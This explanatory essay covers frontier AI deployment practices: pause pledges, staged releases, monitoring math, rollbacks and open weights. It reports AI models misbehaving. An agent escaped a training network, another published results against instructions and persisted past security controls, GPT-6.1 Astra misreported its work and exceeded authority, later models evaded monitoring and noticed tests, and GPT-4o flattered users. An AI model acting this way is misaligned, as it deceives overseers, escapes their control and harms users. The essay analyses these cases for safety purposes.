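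Anthropic's original policy set how often the company had to test its models, and also required it to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies on published risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

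OpenAI had already made a similar exception in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports point to a weakness in any rule about how often to test, since a company under pressure can keep to its schedule by making each test shallower.

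The argument for these exits is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. That is a serious argument, but the exits make the rule weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to hurry.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI moved its tests earlier because of the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company linked its slower pace to that incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on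 a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes the arrangement in detail.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains the model without an internet connection and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated environment. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before this stage, testers check whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and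 they replay records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Public release brings far more users, some of them hostile, so it requires a wider set of tests. For the most capable models, these include tests by outside organisations.

This is clearly better than a single gate before release, because the internal stage is where a model first gains the power to damage the company's own systems. But a lot can happen within one stage. On 20 September, an agent learning to use search found a fault in the training network and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. No quarterly test or stage review could have caught this while it was happening,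 so OpenAI also monitors models continuously.

OpenAI admits that requiring stronger evidence of safety during training will slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has not published a fixed interval between tests within a stage.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two delays that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026. The company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research.

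In recursive self-improvement, an AI model builds a better successor without human guidance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI. The model built in one step would carry out the next, and faults could pass from one version to another before a person had studied either.

If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, which is significant because, as Amodei notes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In 14 days it grows by about 8%. But the effect of the wait depends on how long it takes to build a new generation of models. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day pause lengthens it by less than 8%, and by even less if researchers keep working with the older model. If AI shortened a generation to 30 days, the same pause would lengthen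 it by almost half. The rule therefore has little effect today and would have more as the loop got faster. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits in this respect.

Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. If a generation takes 30 days, the wait would make each round three to four times as long. It would also give testers a reasonable chance to study each model, whereas two weeks is a short time to test a model on long or unusual tasks.

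The wait is part of a larger plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest systems first. But he wants the law to block training or deployment when a model passes certain thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that the law would also bind competitors.

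### The limits OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. They asked the industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and to adjust the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Anews, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of an aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. In 2023, Altman defended gradual deployment mainly because it gave society time to adapt. He and Brockman now suggest that some steps may be too large even if society has that time.

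Their first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without stating it, and a developer could measure this difference before allowing the next step.

Any shared threshold also needs a shared measure of capability. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for one, and Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

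**(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)**

Suppose a language model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so developers could set thresholds before their models reach them. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories would have trouble comparing their values, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The result depends on which text a company uses and how it divides words into pieces. He also admits that perplexity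 does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which have produced a good part of recent progress. A training-compute rule has much the same blind spot. OpenAI has published a series of its own perplexity values, but outsiders cannot verify them.

Altman and Brockman propose a cadence of steps and tests, but nobody has yet chosen the thresholds, and they leave open who would enforce the limits. Business Standard points out that nobody has agreed how far beyond human ability a system may go, or how to tell whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

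### Whether the slowdown is real, and whom it serves

Critics doubted Anthropic's announcement immediately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside the company could know that the delay happened, when only Anthropic saw the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, which is exempt. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

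Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement there carries legal risk. Another LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, points to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. But the prospectus also shows that the company had decided on the delay by late October, before it presented it as part of a programme for slowing the industry. Outsiders cannot tell from the prospectus or the staff transfers how much safer the next model will be.

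Some critics also alleged self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for leading laboratories would let established companies set the terms and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. Others suggested that Anthropic had missed a deadline and wanted the law to make its competitors wait. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had answered Amodei's earlier essay in September by telling laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel.

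Amodei has an interest in the outcome, as Altman does. A compulsory wait would delay Anthropic too, but if every company waited equally long, the present leaders would find it easier to stay ahead. RogerDearnaley's defence is that it is rational for a company that expects its rivals to be less careful to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. That position is consistent with both a sincere concern for safety and a wish to protect a lead. It is better to judge the rule by whether it would still be useful if a competitor had proposed it. A mandatory wait supervised by an independent agency would pass that test more easily than Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

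Foreign competition is harder to answer. The American law Amodei proposes would not bind Chinese developers, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new generation could use up that lead within a few generations if Chinese companies kept their present pace. He therefore combines the law with talks with China and controls on chip exports, but the law would take effect whether or not the talks succeeded.

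Delaying releases can also make some steps larger. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker cites unnamed people who say that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have sold. If a company keeps training while it withholds its models, the public eventually gets several generations of progress at once. With a four-month doubling time, a company that releases a model every six months takes steps of about 2.8 times, and if it skips one release, the next step is eight times. Delaying pre-training avoids this problem because it slows the development of models as well as the public's access to them.

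## Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal

In a staged release, a fault that testing missed reaches a small number of people before it reaches the public. Between stages, the company looks for malicious use and studies possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research of this kind takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

### Who goes first, and what the company watches

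The first users are usually the company's own employees. Outside partners may follow under a legal agreement, and then a small share of ordinary customers. OpenAI tries new versions of ChatGPT on this last group in A/B tests, where some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and OpenAI compares the results. A company can also release a model's abilities in stages. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planned to offer the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

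The company has to choose what to monitor. An A/B test usually measures approval, such as how often people click "thumbs up", and patterns of use, which is enough to tell whether people dislike a new version. For an agent, the company also needs a record of its actions. To find misuse, the company has to look for suspicious accounts and read the forums where attackers talk.

The company should also decide before the first stage which results would justify widening access and which would require stopping the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to treat an ambiguous result as good news, especially when a competitor is about to launch. It needs to keep an earlier version ready to run, because it can't roll back without one.

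Choosing trustworthy users makes a trial safer but less informative. Vetted security teams are unlikely to use a model for crime, so giving it to them first reveals its accidental failures but very little about misuse. Invited users may also hesitate to criticise a company that can take away their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. The board would look for a wide range of uses, and auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

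Every extra partner also makes a leak more likely. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted machines before it published the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked the weights 12 days later, which ended the first stage of the release.

### The price of finding a rare flaw

Suppose a flaw occurs once in 100,000 sessions, where a session is one conversation or task. By the formula given earlier, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of producing at least one case. A million sessions will produce about ten cases.

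But a case is useful to the company only if somebody notices it. If monitoring picks up one case in five, the company will learn of the flaw about once in 500,000 sessions:

| Sessions | Average number of cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance that monitoring notices one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The company would therefore have only about a 2% chance of noticing anything during the trial of 10,000 sessions. Even after a million sessions, there is a 14% chance that it would have noticed nothing.

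The average number of cases up to the first one noticed, *N*, follows from a short argument. At least one case has to occur. Four times out of five, monitoring misses it and the wait begins again, which gives:

***N* = 1 + (4/5) × *N*, so *N* = 5**

This number depends only on the quality of the monitoring. A slower rollout doesn't reduce it, but it does reduce the number of cases that occur afterwards, while engineers are responding. If they take three days, a system with a million sessions a day will produce about 30 more cases. At 10,000 sessions a day, the average is 0.3, so there will usually be none.

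Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal let a company find minor failures with little harm. But even perfect monitoring detects a failure only after it happens, so the company would discover a fault that causes a catastrophe too late, unless the same fault caused milder failures first.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before companies have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He is right to the extent that users at each stage suffer any harm the company learns from.

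### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of the four versions, which had 124 million parameters, because it was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

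OpenAI improvised part of this plan. At first it simply withheld the full model, and according to MIT Technology Review it adopted the term "staged release" in May.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between the stages of GPT-2's release. Four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on the writings of four extremist ideologies, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for them, which showed that it could be misused. To find out whether anybody was misusing it, OpenAI's staff watched public forums. They found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI thought press coverage had attracted them.

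This monitoring covered amateurs much better than professionals. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three levels of skill and admitted that the most skilled, such as groups backed by states, were very hard to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI's report in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse was therefore good evidence that spammers were not misusing the model, but only weak evidence that the same was true of intelligence services.

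Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found news stories written by three of the versions. OpenAI published average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the next version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The increases were getting smaller in this case, but the same reasoning is risky as a general habit, because many small increases can add up to a large one without any single step seeming worth stopping for.

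OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, because most text is written by people. Suppose one article in 100 comes from a machine and the detector errs 5% of the time in either direction. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 written by machines and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

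By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. By then, withholding the full version did little to protect the public. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

Negotiating separately with each partner during the staged release of GPT-2 was slow, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. OpenAI also found it hard to learn how far other laboratories had got, because they kept unpublished work private. The most important part of the method went untested. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change its plan for the fourth, but neither gave it cause to stop, so it's unknown whether it would have. Because each stage put a set of weights on the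 internet, OpenAI could withhold the next version but couldn't withdraw the ones it had already released.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, making the answers look preferable without improving them.

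OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

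The update did well on almost everything OpenAI measured. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking with each new model, and the only warning came from some of them, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

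A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the flaw wasn't rare and users in the trial must have met it often. But the trial measured their approval, which was close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to maximise. A model trained to please people will do well on such a test. In terms of the five conditions for learning from use, the failure was visible, but nobody recognised it as a failure.

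Once OpenAI recognised it, the withdrawal was fairly quick:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI first changed the instructions, which quickly fixed part of the problem, and then began the rollback. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout had reached everyone within about a day of reaching its first users, too fast for complaints from the first group to protect the rest.

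OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its checks before release. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some versions early and comment on them. It also promised to give more weight to its human testers' judgement and, because it had decided that no launch is really "small", to announce even small updates.

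These repairs are sensible, and the case is good evidence that the loop can work when failures are mild and reversible. But the rollback could not undo any bad decisions people had made on the model's advice.

### A model that would not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described the staged release of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The release had never gone beyond the company's own staff. About two months before the paper was published, OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

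After its usual tests, OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of employees, under monitoring. This trial revealed kinds of misbehaviour that none of the tests had captured. Earlier models generally stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published its results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and persisted after a security control blocked its first attempt.

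Neither case was necessarily rare in the sense used in the earlier arithmetic. A fault that appears only after an hour of failed attempts will not appear in a ten-minute test, however often testers repeat it. The tests were too short, and the faults appeared during real work. Monitoring had a similar weakness because many of its controls judged one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

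OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents, so that the next version would be tested in the situations where this one had failed. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

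OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small number of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a case where the model explored colleagues' computing resources without a good reason. The company then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

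This is probably the best example of limited release working as its supporters intend. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, monitored them, and repaired the model before letting more people use it. The result is less reassuring because OpenAI graded the severity of the missed cases itself and did not report how many sessions it had monitored, so readers cannot estimate how often the remaining faults occur. The replay also covered known incidents, so it was a good test of whether OpenAI had repaired those faults but a poor way to find new ones.

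Withdrawal also has limits when a model can act. The model had published an improved method in a public contest for training small language models. OpenAI quickly took the results down, but other contestants had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. Taking down the page would have helped little if the model had leaked a password or malicious software instead of a useful idea.

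Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of the same month. If so, the company was protecting its customers better than it was protecting outsiders from its own tests.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Governments also began to influence who got a model first. In late June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request and released the model only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI shared the partners' details with the government, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. President Trump had signed an order that month creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before trusted partners received it.

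Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. His objection is reasonable, because officials who choose users for national security may not choose those who would find the most faults. A neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021 would have a different purpose. The arrangement was temporary, as OpenAI had said it would be. By early September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the baseline for the speed of the company's coding product.

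Anthropic had faced a harsher intervention on 12 June, when the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all users. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has the safeguards for general use, while Mythos has some of them lifted. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Fable later returned to the market too, and by November PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* was comparing OpenAI's prices with those of a successor, Fable 5.2.

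The episode shows how crude withdrawal can be, since an order about some users led to the loss of service for all of them.

Google similarly restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today. By November it was offering another model in the series, Gemini 4 Neon, at less than half the price of the leading models.

Some restrictions have been short. PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI had begun selling two models with strong cyber abilities, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, to the public two weeks after reserving comparable abilities for vetted security teams. The models have safeguards against misuse, but two weeks of use by defenders is a poor test of those safeguards, because defenders have little reason to attack them. The restriction may still have given security teams time to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

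### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, partly because of its results on a new test built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

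GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained them in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. The model was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

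These two faults are particularly harmful to iterative deployment. Users who don't know what an agent did can't report what went wrong, so dishonesty reduces the share of failures that monitoring detects. If that share falls from one in five to one in 50, an average of 50 failures will have occurred by the time one is detected, instead of five. An agent that exceeds its authority can also do more damage each time it fails. OpenAI was right to treat both faults as reasons not to release the model.

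Altman described the decision as normal, since the model would not have been good for users. thezvi welcomed it and argued that releases were frequent enough for everyone to skip one. Withholding a model is much less disruptive than recalling one, because no customers depend on it yet. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later models in the GPT-6 series.

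In October OpenAI published a safety document for another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The sections on Terra in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests of whether the model deceives users and respects warnings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used the interval to establish stronger safeguards.

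OpenAI may not have fully repaired the faults. According to its summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading one form of monitoring in some tests. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading as models improve, an unchanged score means that developers are losing ground.

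OpenAI may have decided that the remaining dishonesty was mild enough to accept, or that its monitoring could contain it. Either decision could be legitimate, but an outsider could judge it only with the scores of both the withheld model and its replacement, and the level that OpenAI had set in advance as unacceptable.

In late November, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. Plus, Pro and business customers got it first, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, and OpenAI gave no date for free users. In October, by contrast, it had released GPT-6 with a new interface to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. If each of them had one session, a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear 12,000 times. Starting with paying customers reduces that number, whatever OpenAI's reason for doing it. It works as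 a safety trial only if OpenAI looks for particular faults while those customers use the model and is prepared to withhold it from everyone else if it finds them.

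## Publishing model weights: more testers, no withdrawal

OpenAI took about a day to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It could act that quickly because it ran every copy of the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to undo a release. Supporters of publication think it is still better for safety, because anyone can then examine the model, find its faults and repair them.

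### The case for open platforms

LeCun made this argument in July 2025, a few months before he left Meta, in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that open platforms have historically been safer because more people examine them, and that open research advances faster because more people can contribute. But the danger he stressed most was concentrated power. He expects people to do everything online through AI assistants. If only a few companies supply them, people will have little choice about the assistants' biases, languages and values. LeCun wants a wide variety of assistants for the same reason people want a varied press.

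Some communities already build models that no large company would find profitable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the people who gave them.

The argument about power is separate from the argument about faults, since a model could work perfectly and still give its owner too much influence. Publishing weights would only partly reduce that influence if LeCun's own forecast is right. He expects two or three foundation models to dominate, one or two of them open. Most people would then be altering what a few organisations had built, and would depend on those organisations to keep publishing.

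Thompson pressed LeCun for evidence that openness makes AI safer. He also objected to the comparison with jets, because governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun conceded that designing guardrails to keep AI systems from dangerous acts was "not a solved problem". He has continued to compare AI with jets since leaving Meta.

Better evidence for openness came from the break-in at Hugging Face. When the company investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, it tried advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that these models' guardrails mistook the company's reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed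 a letter arguing more generally that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them.

Publication also makes tests easier to reproduce. If a company changes or retires a closed model, nobody can repeat earlier tests of it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that providers can't change or retire a published model in this way, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. With them, researchers can study what happens inside the model, or retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary questions would miss.

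### Why weights are not like source code

LeCun expects open AI platforms to become as dominant as Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Because Linux's source code is public, a programmer who notices a fault can find the lines responsible and write a correction. Other programmers check it, and a new version goes out to users.

This process is much harder with a neural network. A model consists of billions of numbers, and usually no one can trace a bad answer to a small group of them. Repairing the model requires training it further and then checking for side effects. Published weights resemble a finished program without its source code. The nearest equivalent of source code is the training data and the instructions for using it, which developers rarely release in full. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the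 data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Repairs to open-source software and to published models also differ in who has to install them. If a web browser has a security hole, attackers can rob users who don't update it, so users have a good reason to install the repair. The same is true of a model that gives bad medical advice. But if a model helps people write malicious software, the criminals using it would have to install the repaired version, and they have no good reason to.

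Suppose a fault appears 100 times a day in a published model. The developer releases a repaired version, and 70% of usage moves to it. The old version will still produce 30 failures a day, and the developer has no way to stop them. If the failures are useful to attackers, they will keep using the old version, and the number of failures may hardly fall.

After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, researchers discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model's hosts eventually took it down, but copies continued to circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

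### What the loop loses and what it gains

| Part of the loop | Model on the company's own machines | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The company widens access as evidence comes in | Possible only before publication |
| Monitoring | The company can look for misuse and failures | The company learns what users choose to report |
| Safeguards | The company can add filters and ban users | Users can leave out filters and train away refusals |
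| Repair | One change reaches everybody | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Rollback | Hours or days | Impossible |
| Outside study | Through an interface, on the company's terms | Anyone can inspect, alter and retest the same model |

The loss of monitoring matters even for accidental faults. If people running a published model report only one failure in 500, the developer will first hear of a failure after an average of 500 have happened, compared with five in the earlier example of a monitored release. The reports may be better, though, because some of these users are engineers who can work out what went wrong.

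Publishing a model's weights is therefore most useful for finding faults that researchers can look for, such as a bias or a hidden ability. It is less useful for finding faults that appear only in ordinary use, and it does the most harm when the fault is something attackers want.

### Marginal risk

Whether to publish a model also depends on what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers and governments judge publication by its marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. If a published model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium and a library book explains it equally well, the model's marginal risk is small, even if its answer looks alarming.

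*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of the method. Applied to a worry that an open model will help criminals break into computers, they would be:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack, what they would attack and how the model would help.
2. Work out how much of this already happens without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope with it.
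4. Show how much the published weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and his colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps. A study might show that a model could write a convincing fraudulent email without examining whether criminals lacked such emails or whether spam filters would catch them. They concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. They considered the risk low where society had already coped with similar technology, such as automated tools for finding holes in software.

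The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a July 2024 report. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

The method has held up better than the early findings. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, at every level from novice to expert. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before it stalled. The simulation had no defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But it does mean the 2024 conclusion is out of date for present models. Kapoor and his colleagues had written that the risk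 would change as models and defences did.

The method also puts much of the burden of proof on those who want to restrict publication, and evidence about a new ability may arrive only after the weights are published. A company can correct this mistake with a closed model, but it can't withdraw published weights, so the fourth step has to be right the first time for an open model.

### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

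Until 2025, developers of open models mostly tested safety by checking how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. This tells them little about what an attacker could do after retraining the model. OpenAI tried a harder test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could make it.

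They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. It soon refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity. In biology, the model used a web browser to practise answering specialist questions and finding errors that another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which competitors break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

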